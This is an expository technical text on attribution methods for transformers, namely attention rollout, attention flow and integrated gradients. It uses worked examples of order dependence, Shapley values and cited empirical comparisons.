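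### What a known order settles in a transformer

A transformer's layers also have an order, but it is known rather than assumed. In a forward pass, the computation that turns an input into an output, each layer runs after the layers below it, so layer 5 can affect layer 8 but not the reverse. The attention heads within a layer run in parallel, so they don't affect one another. When a model generates text, each new token becomes part of the next input, so a high layer can influence a lower one in a later pass. This resembles a VAR, in which any variable can affect any other from the next period on.

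Kilian and colleagues point out that when economic reasoning shows one order to be correct, the estimated responses are unique. A transformer's architecture establishes the order with more certainty. If *u₁* and *u₂* were the outputs of two layers, with layer 1 below layer 2, the version of the example that puts variable 2 first would be impossible. Changing layer 1's output would then show whether it affects layer 2.

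Knowing the order of computation still doesn't determine how to divide an interaction. In the first example, layer A is below layer B, so their interaction of 3 must be B's response to A, not the reverse. In a VAR, this is the causal information the economist lacks. But the 3 disappears if either layer is off, and A running first doesn't determine which layer should get the credit.

The same order of computation is consistent with two conventions for assigning credit. One credits the source, as in a VAR, where shock 1 gets credit for every effect it passes on to variable 2, so A gets 5 and B gets 1. The other credits the layer that wrote the output to the residual stream, so A gets 2 and B gets 4. These are the two sequential decompositions from the first example. Reversing the order in a VAR changes the claim about what affects what, so two conflicting orders can't both be right. But turning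 B on before A in a network is only a choice about which experiment to run first. A still runs before B whenever both are on, and the four outputs in the original table stay the same.

A VAR doesn't have this problem because the economist divides credit only among the shocks. In the first version of the example, shock 1 contributes 0.5*e₁* to variable 2 whatever the value of *e₂*, and the coefficient of 0.5 is a fixed feature of the economy that gets no credit. If the economist also gave the coefficient credit, it would interact with the shock as characteristics and returns do in the wage gap. A layer acts like both a shock and a coefficient. B adds 1 by itself, and A adds another 3 through B.

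## Attention rollout: multiplying attention across layers

Attention rollout is a simple way to trace a transformer's output back through its layers. It combines the attention weights of all layers to estimate how much of each original token reaches each position. Abnar and Zuidema (2020) proposed it in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* because attention weights are hard to interpret in the higher layers. A weight in layer 6 shows how much one position draws on another, but by then the vector at each position already mixes information from many tokens, so a high weight on the position of the word "key" doesn't mean that the model is using that word.

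### The algorithm

The method needs only the attention weights from one run of the model. For each layer, the researcher averages the weights of all the heads into one matrix *W*. Row *i* contains the weights that position *i* places on every position, which sum to 1.

The next step accounts for the residual connection, which adds the output of attention to the vector already at a position. Let *V* be the matrix of vectors at all positions, and suppose that attention simply averages them. A layer then turns *V* into *V* + *WV* = (*I* + *W*)*V*, where *I* is the identity matrix. Dividing by 2 makes each row sum to 1 again:

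$$A = 0.5\,W + 0.5\,I.$$

The last step is to multiply these matrices from the first layer to the last, with each new layer on the left:

$$R = A_L A_{L-1} \cdots A_1.$$

The entry in row *i* and column *j* is the score of token *j* for position *i*. It is the sum of the weights of all the routes by which information could get from *j* to *i*, where each route has one position at each layer. The weight of a route is the product of the weights along it. If each weight is the proportion of information that passes from one position to the next, the product is the proportion that reaches the end of the route.

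Each row of rollout scores adds up to 1 rather than to the model's output, and no score can be negative, even for a word that makes the model's answer less likely. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) contrasts rollout with relevance propagation, which distributes the predicted class's score backward through attention and MLPs and keeps the total the same at every layer.

### The original experiment

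Abnar and Zuidema trained a small transformer to predict whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural. After "the key to the cabinets", for example, the answer depends on "key", not "cabinets". The model had six layers with eight heads each and was right 96% of the time. It had no causal mask, so every position could attend to every other. It made its prediction from an extra token called CLS, so the CLS row of *R* gives each word's score.

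Abnar and Zuidema compared these scores with two other measures of importance. Blank-out replaces one token at a time with a marker for an unknown word and records how much the probability of the right answer changes. Input gradients measure how sensitive the output is to small changes in a token's vector. The table gives average rank correlations for 2,000 test sentences, except in the last column, which is for 100 sentences and DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model adapted to classify sentiment. Attention flow is a related method that treats attention weights as capacities instead of proportions.

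| Token scores | Verb model: blank-out | Verb model: gradients | DistilBERT: gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention, layer 1 | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.12 |
| Raw attention, layer 6 | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.09 |
| Attention rollout, layer 6 | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.13 |
| Attention flow, layer 6 | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.14 |

For the verb model, rollout does far better than the last layer's attention weights, the comparison people usually cite. But it hardly improves on the first layer's weights, which need no multiplication. For DistilBERT, all the correlations are close to zero. The results also vary a lot between sentences, and rollout's correlation of 0.71 has a standard deviation of 0.24. Abnar and Zuidema advise interpreting the scores cautiously because the method makes many simplifying assumptions.

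### Token scores and layer shares

Rollout's token scores don't depend on an order of switching, because the method doesn't switch anything. The researcher has to multiply the matrices in the order of the layers, which the architecture determines, so a given set of matrices produces only one *R*.

Order dependence returns when someone asks how much each layer contributed to a score. This means decomposing a product of matrices, as in the Dutch accounts. A natural baseline is the identity matrix, which stands for a layer that leaves every position with its own information. Suppose there are two tokens and two layers:

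$$A_1=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0.4&0.6\end{pmatrix},\qquad A_2=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0.5&0.5\end{pmatrix},\qquad A_2A_1=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0.7&0.3\end{pmatrix}.$$

The second token's final weight on the first is 0.7 with both layers on, 0.4 with only layer 1 on, 0.5 with only layer 2 on, and 0 with both off.

| Order of switching | Layer 1 | Layer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| layer 1 first | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| layer 2 first | 0.2 | 0.5 |

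Which layer is more important depends on the order in which they are switched on. The interaction is 0.7 − 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.2, because layer 2 replaces some of the information that layer 1 adds. Layer 1 fills 40% of the second position with information from the first token, and layer 2 then replaces half of what is at that position, including half of what layer 1 put there. This loss reduces the contribution of whichever layer is switched on second by 0.2.

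The shares depend on which layer the researcher switches on first. The order of multiplication doesn't cause this, because *A₁A₂* happens to equal *A₂A₁* here and swapping the layers themselves would change nothing.

Averaging the two orders gives Shapley values of 0.3 for layer 1 and 0.4 for layer 2. In a real network, the exact average needs a run for every subset of layers, but for rollout there is a much cheaper way. Replace every *A* with a mixture (1 − *t*)*I* + *tA*, which moves all the layers from off to on together as *t* goes from 0 to 1. The Shapley value of layer *ℓ* is then

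$$\int_0^1 M_L(t)\cdots M_{\ell+1}(t)\,(A_\ell-I)\,M_{\ell-1}(t)\cdots M_1(t)\,dt,\qquad M_k(t)=(1-t)I+tA_k.$$

Rollout is a product with one matrix per layer, so the expression inside the integral is a polynomial in *t*, and a standard numerical method can compute the integral exactly from a few values of *t*. For 96 layers, 48 values are enough. This shortcut doesn't carry over to the transformer itself.

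### What it means for a layer to be off

The identity matrix isn't the only possible baseline. A researcher could instead remove a layer's attention and leave the residual connection at its weight of one half, so that the layer's matrix becomes 0.5*I*. The product then expands into separate terms:

$$A_2A_1 = 0.25\,(I + W_1 + W_2 + W_2W_1).$$

In the example, the second row of *W₁* is (0.8, 0.2) and that of *W₂* is (1, 0). The score of 0.7 therefore consists of 0.2 from layer 1 alone, 0.25 from layer 2 alone and 0.25 from the two together. The interaction was −0.2 with the first baseline and is +0.25 with this one, so whether the two layers duplicate or reinforce each other depends on what "off" means.

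Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Order-Level Attention Similarity Across Language Models*, apply this expansion to whole language models. At each layer, information can pass through attention or bypass it, so *N* layers give 2^*N* combinations. They group the combinations by the number of layers in which information passes through attention. They call this number the "order", which is unrelated to the order of switching. With 12 layers, 4,083 of the 4,096 combinations use attention in at least two layers. Almost all of the total in each row of *R* therefore comes from interactions between layers, so the credit each layer gets depends heavily on how one divides those interactions.

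Grouping terms by the number of attention steps keeps a report of interactions short, since 12 layers give only 13 groups. A group doesn't show which layers were involved, but Liang and colleagues found that the groups contain information that the full rollout obscures. In the models they tested, rollout looked much the same for every text because nearly all the weight went to attention sinks, a few unimportant tokens such as the marker at the start. Liang and colleagues trained an image classifier on maps from several models to recognize which text had produced a given map, then tested it on maps from Qwen2-1.5B, which was not used in training. It identified 28% of the texts from full rollout maps, 53% from the terms with one attention step and 77% from the terms with three.

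In a shallow model, the interaction term may hardly matter. Lin, Li and Yang (2024), in *Self-Attention in Transformer Networks Explains Monkeys' Gaze Pattern in Pac-Man Game*, trained a two-layer transformer to predict which way two monkeys would turn in the video game. The parts of the maze with the highest rollout scores were close to where the monkeys looked, although the training data contained no eye movements. The interaction term *W₂W₁* was much smaller than the other two terms, and dropping it left the scores almost unchanged. Each row of a product of attention matrices sums to 1, so the interaction term is probably small because its weight is spread thinly over the whole maze.

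Without the product term, each layer has its own term, so there is no order to choose. Layer 1 attended mainly to Pac-Man and to objects that gave rewards, while layer 2 responded to the other objects' positions relative to Pac-Man. But this division applies only to the rollout formula. When Lin and colleagues altered what layer 1's attention passed on about Pac-Man, layer 2's attention pattern changed substantially.

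Like the path expansion of Elhage and colleagues, rollout treats the attention weights as given, so its product leaves out this interaction. The shares of 0.4 and 0.3 in the two-token example leave it out too. These shares describe the effect of replacing a matrix in a formula, which may be quite different from the effect of turning off the layer in the model.

### The weight of the residual connection

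Rollout also involves choices unrelated to the order of switching, the most important of which is probably the weight of one half for the residual connection. That weight would be right if attention's output were about as large as the vector it is added to, but the output is often much smaller. *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (2021) measured how much of each new vector came from other positions. The average was about 16% to 19% when the measurement included the sizes of the vectors, the residual connection and layer norm, compared with 48% to 49% when it included only attention weights and the residual connection.

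This also affects how much interaction there is to divide. If attention has weight *a* in every layer, the terms with *k* attention steps have a total weight of

$$\binom{N}{k}a^k(1-a)^{N-k}.$$

*Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) derives the same weights for a simplified transformer in which every token attends equally to itself and all earlier tokens. With 12 layers and *a* = 0.5, only 0.3% of the weight is on terms with at most one attention step. With *a* = 0.18, which is closer to the measured values, the share is about a third. The usual weight of one half therefore makes the layers appear to interact far more than a more realistic weight would.

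*GlobEnc* (2022) found that giving the residual connection a fixed weight of one half performed much worse than measuring the weight for each case, but better than leaving the connection out.

The weight matters even more in language models that generate text, where a causal mask lets each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens. The first token therefore takes in nothing from the others, while every later token takes in something from the first. If twelve layers alternated like the two in the example, the second token's weight on the first would rise from 0.7 to more than 0.999. Abnar and Zuidema warned that rollout would favor early tokens in such models unless researchers corrected for the mask. Some of this bias reflects how the models work. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) explains that deeper layers increasingly draw on early positions, but deep language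 models clearly also use the rest of the text.

Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026) prove in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* that, under certain assumptions, the first token ends up with all the influence in a model of unlimited depth if the sum of the attention weights *a* over all layers is infinite, as it is for any fixed weight above zero. Later tokens keep some influence if the sum is finite.

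Herasimchyk and colleagues also estimated a separate weight for each layer from the vectors in actual runs, and compared the resulting rollout with the measured influence of each position. Over 30 combinations of models and datasets, the average distance between them was 0.09, compared with 0.62 when the residual connection was left out and about as much with the usual weight of one half. Because the comparison uses averages over many texts, it shows that a corrected rollout can describe which positions tend to matter, but not that it can identify which words mattered in a particular sentence. For one common type of model, they also had to include more than attention weights in the matrices.

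### Heads, value vectors and MLPs

Rollout also simplifies by averaging the heads in each layer. The product of two averaged matrices is the average of the products for every pairing of a head in one layer with a head in the next. Rollout therefore treats all these pairings as equally effective, although a head may respond strongly to one earlier head's output and not to the others. *Decomposed Attention Fusion in MLLMs for Training-Free Video Reasoning Segmentation* (2025) instead weights each head according to how strongly it attends to visual tokens. This may suit finding objects in video, but it is not a general solution.

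Rollout also ignores the vectors that attention moves between tokens. A head multiplies each token's vector by learned matrices to produce a value vector and then an output. A token with a large attention weight but a tiny value vector contributes almost nothing. Rollout leaves out layer norm and the MLPs too. MLPs can amplify, suppress or combine information that attention has brought together, though they don't move information between tokens.

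Later methods add some of the missing parts. According to *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions* (2024), the ALTI method includes the value vectors, the output matrix, the residual connection and layer norm when it computes contributions within a layer. DecompX also drops rollout's recursive multiplication and instead passes a separate vector for each token's contribution through the model. Layer shares still depend on the order even when the matrices are more accurate. *GlobEnc* includes vector sizes and layer norm too, but it still multiplies the results across layers, so the two-matrix problem remains.

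### What rollout measures

Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026), in *Interior Interpretability with Attention Rollout*, claim much less for rollout than many of its users do. They treat it as a description of how attention passes information between tokens, not as a causal explanation or a faithful attribution of the model's prediction. They trained transformers with 3 to 20 layers to predict people's age from 72 blood measurements and other variables. They measured how rollout changes with depth using the Dobrushin coefficient, the largest difference between any two rows of *R* on a scale from 0 to 1. A coefficient of 0 means that every position has the same mixture of tokens. In the two-token example, the coefficient is 0.3.

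The coefficient fell from 0.17 with 3 layers to 0.0000015 with 20, but the models explained about 69% of the variance in age in both cases. According to rollout, the deeper models had lost practically all the differences between positions. They could still predict age equally well because these models average over all positions before making a prediction. But the result suggests that the similarity of the rows is more an effect of multiplying many matrices than a sign of how well a model works.

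The scores do reflect something the models learned, since they were almost the same for every variable in untrained models and became clearly uneven with training. Biccari and colleagues also compared rollout with a gradient-based approximation to Shapley values. On average, the two methods shared between 50% and 78% of their six highest-ranked variables, depending on the model's depth, while random rankings would share about 8%. Over all 72 variables, however, the two rankings were almost uncorrelated. Rollout may help pick out a few important variables, but there is little reason to trust its ranking of the rest.

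*An equality condition for the Dobrushin bound on attention rollout* (Rola, 2026) gives a clearer example of rollout failing to describe a model. DINOv2-L is a 24-layer image model that represents a picture as a grid of patches. Its average rollout has a coefficient of 0.0022, which implies that all the patches end up with nearly the same representation. But people successfully use these representations to label individual pixels and estimate their depth, which would be impossible if the patches were interchangeable. Rola concludes that whatever keeps the patches' representations distinct must lie in the parts of the model that rollout omits or simplifies: value vectors, MLPs, normalization and the true weight of the residual connection.

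Tests that change the input give mixed results. Jia, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, trained four networks to recognize defects on semiconductor wafers and paired each with a suitable explanation method. They removed more and more of the pixels that each method ranked highest and measured the model's average confidence. A lower average is better because it means the method found pixels that the model depended on.

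When Jia and colleagues replaced pixels with zeros, the network explained by rollout had the best score of the four, 0.221 (lower is better). When they blurred the pixels instead, it scored 0.693, the second worst. Blurring may leave enough of a defect for the model to recognize, whereas zeros erase it completely. The choice of baseline therefore affects how good the token scores appear, as well as how credit is divided among layers. The ranking doesn't test rollout alone, because the study paired different networks with different methods. On the same network, a method that masks random parts of the image did better than rollout, scoring 0.093 under zero replacement, but it needs 4,000 runs per image where rollout needs one.

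*Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) tested rollout in language models against the measured effects of interventions inside the model. One component of its own method traces attention and value vectors along routes that end at the position of the predicted token. Replacing this component with ordinary rollout reduced agreement with the measured effects, even though rollout followed only routes that the causal mask allows.

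## Attention flow: the most that attention could carry

Attention flow is Abnar and Zuidema's other method for tracing attention through a transformer. It uses the same attention weights as rollout but computes how much of each token could reach the output, rather than how much does. The two methods did about equally well in the verb-number experiment. *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations* (Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2021) argues that attention flow's scores are Shapley values, which would remove order dependence without any averaging, but the proof relies on a payoff that cannot depend on the order.

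### Filling a network

The maximum flow problem dates from 1954, when it served as a simplified model of Soviet railway traffic. Picture a network of water pipes with a source where water enters and a sink where it leaves. Each pipe, or edge, has a capacity, the most it can carry. If *c_uv* is the capacity of the edge from node *u* to node *v* and *f_uv* is the amount it carries, a flow has to satisfy

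$$0\le f_{uv}\le c_{uv},\qquad \sum_u f_{uv}=\sum_w f_{vw}.$$

The second condition, conservation, requires the flow into each node *v* between the source and the sink to equal the flow out of it. The maximum flow is the greatest amount that can pass from source to sink under these conditions.

A simple algorithm finds the maximum flow by repeatedly choosing a route with spare capacity and sending as much flow along it as the edge with the least spare capacity allows. It may redirect flow it sent earlier, and it stops when no route has spare capacity. The maximum flow always equals the lowest total capacity of any cut, where a cut is a set of edges whose removal would separate the source from the sink.

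### Attention weights as capacities

In attention flow, each node is a position at one layer. The capacities are the entries of the matrices *A* that rollout multiplies, which are half attention and half residual connection. The source is the position from which the model makes its prediction, and the sink is one input token. That token's score is the maximum flow from source to sink, so the researcher solves a separate problem for every token.

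Attention flow values a single route at the smallest weight among its edges, because the route can carry no more than that. If a route has two edges with weights of 0.5 and 0.4, attention flow gives it 0.4, while rollout multiplies the weights and gives it 0.2. The difference grows with depth. For a route of twelve edges, each with a weight of 0.5, attention flow gives 0.5 and rollout gives about 0.0002.

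In the two-token example from the previous section, the second position can draw on the first token by two routes, one with edges of 0.5 and 1 and the other with edges of 0.5 and 0.4. The routes share no edge, so the token's flow is the sum of each route's smaller edge, 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9, compared with a rollout score of 0.7. When routes do share an edge, their sum could exceed what that edge can carry, so the method needs a maximum flow algorithm.

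Attention flow takes much longer to compute than rollout. Abnar and Zuidema give a computing time proportional to *dn*² for rollout and *d*²*n*⁴ for attention flow, where *d* is the number of layers and *n* is the number of tokens. Doubling the length of a text therefore makes rollout take 4 times as long and attention flow 16 times as long. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) leaves attention flow out of its tests for this reason, and *AtMan* (2023) describes it as requiring too much computation for large language models.

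In *Maximum Flow and Minimum-Cost Flow in Almost-Linear Time*, Chen, Kyng and colleagues (2022) have since found an algorithm whose running time is almost proportional to the number of edges. This closes most of the gap in theory, but not yet in practice. In *Generalized Attention Flow*, Azarkhalili and Libbrecht (2025) measured 0.15 seconds for rollout and 2.3 seconds for attention flow on one ten-word sentence.

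### Two inputs behind one edge

Suppose the output connects to a middle node through an edge of capacity 0.6, and the middle node connects to two inputs through edges of capacity 0.5 each. Either input alone can receive a flow of 0.5, but together they can receive only 0.6, because both flows must pass through the first edge.

| Method | Input 1 | Input 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| separate maximum flows | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
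| joint flow, input 1 filled first | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| joint flow, input 2 filled first | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Shapley value | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The two inputs have an interaction of 0.6 − 0.5 − 0.5 = −0.4, and the order determines which input's score is reduced by 0.4. Computing each flow separately avoids choosing an order, but the scores then add up to more than the network can carry.

Computing one joint flow makes the scores add up, but they then depend on a choice hidden in the software. Any split from 0.5 and 0.1 to 0.1 and 0.5 is a maximum flow, and the algorithm returns whichever one it finds. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht show that this is common in practice. They built each sentence's network in two equivalent forms, the second with the source and sink swapped and every edge reversed. The total flow was always the same, but the tokens' scores differed for every sentence tested.

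The order of layers can matter too. In the two-token example, suppose a layer that is off has the identity matrix. Layer 1 alone gives the first token a flow of 0.4, layer 2 alone gives it 0.5, and both together give it 0.9, so there is no interaction. But if layer 1's weight on the first token rises from 0.4 to 0.6, the three flows become 0.6, 0.5 and 1.0. Layer 1 then gets 0.6 if it is turned on first and 0.5 if it is turned on second. In a longer text, a token may reach the output only by moving once in each layer. Neither layer alone then gives it any flow, so whichever layer is turned on second gets all the credit.

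### The Shapley proof

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky define a game whose players are nodes in the same layer, such as the input tokens. They compute one maximum flow *f* for the whole network. The payoff of a set of players *S* is the part of this flow that passes through them:

$$v(S)=\sum_{i\in S} f_i,$$

where *f_i* is the flow through player *i*. Blocking a player removes *f_i* from the total. It doesn't change the flow through the other players, because nodes in the same layer have no connections to one another and nobody recomputes *f*. So *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) is *f_i* for every *S*. A player adds the same amount in every order, so its Shapley value is *f_i* too.

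The players must all come from one layer because the whole flow passes through every layer. If the players were all the nodes in a 12-layer network, their shares would add up to at least twelve times the total. The theorem can therefore be used to compare tokens within a layer, but not to divide credit among the layers.

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky also argue that ordinary attention weights cannot be Shapley values. They take the payoff to be the sum of all attention weights, so a token's value would have to be the total attention it receives. But the weights from each token that attends to others sum to 1, so that token adds 1 to any set it joins and has a Shapley value of 1. A token that attends to nothing, like those in the input layer, adds 0, because the others redistribute their attention when it is absent. The attention that tokens receive matches these values only in the degenerate case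 where every token receives the same amount.

Their third result concerns leave-one-out scores, which measure how the output changes when one token is removed from the full input. This is a last-in effect, the token's effect when it is added last, which happens in only one *n*th of the orders. The Shapley value also includes the token's effect in all the other orders. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky conclude that the two can't be equal unless the token adds nothing to any smaller set.

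### Additive by construction

The paper's claim about leave-one-out scores holds for most games but not all. In an additive game, a player's last-in effect equals its Shapley value. The attention flow game is additive, so leaving out player *i* lowers the payoff by *f_i*, its Shapley value. The paper's main theorem therefore provides a counterexample to the claim.

The same reasoning shows that the main theorem establishes little. If we assign any number to each token and define the payoff of a set of tokens as the sum of their numbers, each token's number is its Shapley value. This holds for attention weights, rollout scores or random numbers, so meeting Shapley's requirements in such a game is not evidence that the numbers describe the model.

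Rollout scores fit the game that Ethayarajh and Jurafsky define, although they say that rollout cannot give Shapley values. When a model reads its answer from one position, rollout sends one unit from that position and splits it at each node in proportion to the attention weights. No node receives more than 1, so no edge carries more than its weight, and the whole unit reaches the inputs. No flow can be larger, because the edges leaving the output have a total capacity of 1. Rollout is therefore one of the many joint maximum flows, and the proof also applies to it. In the shared-edge example, rollout gives each input 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3.

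A less trivial game would recompute the maximum flow for each set of tokens. In the example, the payoffs would be 0.5 for either input alone and 0.6 for both, and the order would matter again. *Attention Flows for General Transformers* (Metzger, Siber and colleagues, 2022) raises this objection with a very similar network. It points out that nodes in the same layer can compete for capacity later in the network even if they aren't directly connected. The original method could also give two tokens in identical positions unequal shares, which violates the symmetry requirement.

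Metzger and colleagues instead compute a separate maximum flow for each token and define the payoff of a set as the sum of these flows. This makes the scores unique, but the payoff for the two inputs together in the example is 1.0, more than the network can carry. They acknowledge that such scores are Shapley values "trivially".

Azarkhalili and Libbrecht keep the joint flow and add a small penalty that grows without limit as an edge gets close to empty or full. This gives a unique solution between the extremes, which by symmetry assigns 0.3 to each input in the example. But their proof again uses a flow computed only once, so the game is still additive by construction. The result can also differ from the average over orders in the game where the flow is recomputed. If the second input's edge has a capacity of 0.3 instead of 0.5, that average is 0.4 for the first input and 0.2 for the second,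 while the penalty method gives the first input slightly less than 0.4.

None of these payoffs measures the model's output. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky acknowledge that total flow doesn't show whether a prediction is correct, but suggest that it reflects the model's confidence. But when a model predicts from a single position, the total is always 1, however confident the model is.

This matters for one use they propose. If a token has some flow at one layer and none at the next, they infer that the model has already extracted everything the token contains about the answer. But the game doesn't include the answer, and a flow of zero may only mean that the algorithm filled another route first. If the shared edge in the example had a capacity of 0.5, one maximum flow would give the inputs 0.5 and 0, and another would give them 0 and 0.5.

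### From capacity to cause

An attention flow score measures capacity in a graph of attention weights. It isn't an upper limit on a token's effect because, like rollout, it leaves out the value vectors and MLPs. Zero capacity does rule out an effect through attention, but the softmax makes every weight positive, so capacity is zero only where a mask blocks a position. Any other causal claim needs an intervention.

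In one example from Metzger and colleagues, a sentiment classifier rated the sentence "John is a good killer" negative with a probability of 89%. Adding a smiling emoji lowered that probability to 10% and made "positive" the most likely answer. Attention flow still ranked "killer" as the most important word and gave the emoji little weight.

A high attention flow score shows that information could have got through, but not that it did. Tang, Rönchen and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Negation in Neural Machine Translation*, studied why translation models sometimes drop a "not". One model translated a Chinese sentence meaning that Murillo had unhappily heard of something as "fortunately, Murillo knew that". The average attention flow from the translating part of the model to the negation word was between 0.70 and 0.91, and it was hardly related to whether the model translated the word.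 Tang and colleagues conclude that most of the information about the negation got through, so a lack of it did not cause the errors. They may be right, but the scores alone can't establish this. Replacing the negation word and measuring the change in later vectors would be a more direct test.

Attention flow carries some information about what models use. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht masked the highest-scoring words in five text classification datasets and measured how far the probability of the predicted label fell. Flow based on attention weights alone beat rollout on four of the five. It did better on all five when they multiplied each weight by the output's gradient with respect to it, probably because the gradients make the capacities depend on the model's output.

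The scores can also match human behavior without explaining the model. In *Do Transformer Models Show Similar Attention Patterns to Task-Specific Human Gaze?*, Brandl, Eberle and colleagues (2022) compared them with the eye movements of 12 people. Attention flow was a much better predictor of how long readers looked at each word than the last layer's average attention. But when the researchers fed words to a classifier in order of importance, attention flow was worse than relevance scores from two small networks at choosing the words the classifier needed. Training the large models for the task also barely changed their match with the readers, so attention flow may reflect general properties of language more than the particular decision.

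More recent work uses flow for training as well as explanation. *How Does Reasoning Flow?* (2026) assigns credit to individual tokens in reinforcement learning. It adjusts the weights so that only routes leading to the answer count, then uses a flow that divides at each node instead of the maximum flow.

The most direct causal test is in *RIFT*, by Jin, Dong and Li (2026). They gave 576 prompts to four language models with up to 4 billion parameters. Most prompts asked for a value from a list of records, and the rest asked questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. In each prompt they chose 12 tokens, replaced each one twice with a random token of the same kind, and measured how much the model's preference for its answer changed. The table shows the average rank correlation between these effects and three scores. The last column is for their own method, which uses only the best single route from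 each token.

| Task | Attention flow | Rollout | Best single route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up one value | 0.08 | 0.23 | 0.55 |
| Look up a value in two steps | −0.50 | −0.03 | 0.68 |
| Recall the first of two values | −0.04 | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| Answer from a Wikipedia paragraph | 0.14 | 0.32 | 0.68 |

In the three Qwen3 models, attention flow ranked the tokens from earliest to latest in 383 of 384 prompts, regardless of the text. The narrowest cut explains this order. Because of the causal mask, a token's flow can reach the final position only through its own position or a later one, so it can't exceed the total weight that the last layer places on those positions. If the last layer's weights on four tokens are 0.1, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.6, the limits are 1.0, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6. In one of the models, the flow equaled this limit exactly, so the scores didn't depend on anything in the lower layers.

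The position effect comes from combining many routes, since early tokens have far more of them. Counting a route at its smallest weight doesn't seem to be the problem. When Jin and colleagues used that rule but kept only the widest single route, the correlations were between 0.48 and 0.63 across their nine datasets. Metzger and colleagues propose dividing each score by a factor that depends on position, but Jin and colleagues did not test that version, and they used only short prompts of at most 307 tokens.

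For the Wikipedia questions, computing attention flow took about 73 seconds per prompt with the software used. Replacing each token in turn and measuring the effect took less time, 4.4 seconds with one model and 11.4 with the other, although this ran on a graphics processor.

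## Integrated gradients: attribution along a path

Integrated gradients divides the model's output among the parts of the input, unlike rollout and attention flow, which work only on a graph of attention weights. The method moves the input gradually from a baseline, such as a black image, to its actual value, and credits each part with the change in output it causes along the way. All the parts move at once rather than in some order, but this is only one of many possible paths from the baseline to the actual value, and each part's credit depends on the path.

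### Adding up small steps

The gradient of a function *F* is the list of its partial derivatives, each of which gives the rate at which the output changes as one input changes and the others stay fixed. The gradient at the actual input is often a poor measure of how much each input contributed to the output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of an output that rises from 0 to 1 as *x* goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. At *x* = 2 the gradient is zero, even though the output is 1 and would be 0 if *x* were 0.

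Integrated gradients, which they introduced, avoids this by adding up gradients all the way from the baseline. Let *x′* be the baseline and *x* the input, and let *γ(t)* be a path that starts at *x′* when *t* = 0 and ends at *x* when *t* = 1. A path attribution gives input *i* the share

$$\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}(\gamma(t))\,\gamma_i'(t)\,dt.$$

At each small step, it multiplies the partial derivative by the distance that input *i* moves, and it sums the results. Integrated gradients is the case where the path is a straight line:

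$$(x_i-x_i')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\bigl(x'+t(x-x')\bigr)\,dt.$$

In practice, 20 to 300 gradient calculations are enough to approximate the integral.

Sequential decomposition is also a path attribution. Its path follows the edges of a box from the baseline at one corner to the input at the opposite corner. Each edge changes one input variable, which gets credit for the whole change in output along that edge. Ward, Kamkar and Budzik (2020) use this to compare the two methods in *An exploration of the influence of path choice in game-theoretic attribution algorithms*: the *n*! orders are *n*! paths, and the Shapley value is the average of their attributions.

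The shares from any path add up. By the chain rule,

$$\sum_i \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}(\gamma(t))\,\gamma_i'(t)\,dt=\int_0^1 \frac{d}{dt}F(\gamma(t))\,dt=F(x)-F(x').$$

This is the telescoping sum of a sequential decomposition, with infinitely many small steps instead of *n* large ones.

Many neural networks have kinks where the derivative doesn't exist. The original paper requires *F* to be continuous and to have a derivative almost everywhere. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, show that this is not enough. Their version of the proof requires a limit on how fast *F* can change, and a derivative at almost every point of the path. The function max(*x₁*, *x₂*) fails the second condition on the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1). The whole line lies on the kink, so integrated gradients is undefined there.

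### One function, many answers

Take *F* = *x₁x₂*², with the baseline at (0, 0) and the input at (1, 1). The output rises from 0 to 1, and the partial derivatives are *x₂*² and 2*x₁x₂*. On the straight line both inputs equal *t*, so the shares are

$$\int_0^1 t^2\,dt=\tfrac13 \quad\text{and}\quad \int_0^1 2t^2\,dt=\tfrac23.$$

If *x₁* moves first, the output stays at 0 because *x₂* is still 0, so *x₂* gets all the credit when it moves. The reverse order gives all the credit to *x₁*.

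| Method | Share of *x₁* | Share of *x₂* |
|---|---|---|
| *x₁* first, then *x₂* | 0 | 1 |
| *x₂* first, then *x₁* | 1 | 0 |
| straight line | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Shapley value | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The straight line and the Shapley value are both meant to avoid favoring either input, but they give different divisions. Curved paths give others. If *x₂* equals *x₁* to the power *k* along the path, the share of *x₁* is 1/(2*k* + 1), which can be anything from almost 0 to almost 1, depending on *k*. With *k* = 1/2, it equals the Shapley value.

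Along the straight line, integrated gradients divides the credit for a product of powers in proportion to the exponents, which are 1 and 2 here. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, prove this for any number of inputs that start from zero. They regard the equal split as naive for a function like *x₁*¹⁰⁰*x₂*, where integrated gradients gives *x₁* 100/101 of the credit. Their intuition is reasonable, but it depends on how the inputs are measured. If the data recorded *z* = *x₂*² instead of *x₂*, the worked function would be *x₁z*, and integrated gradients would give each input 1/2. Ward and colleagues note that Shapley values stay the same under any such change of scale.

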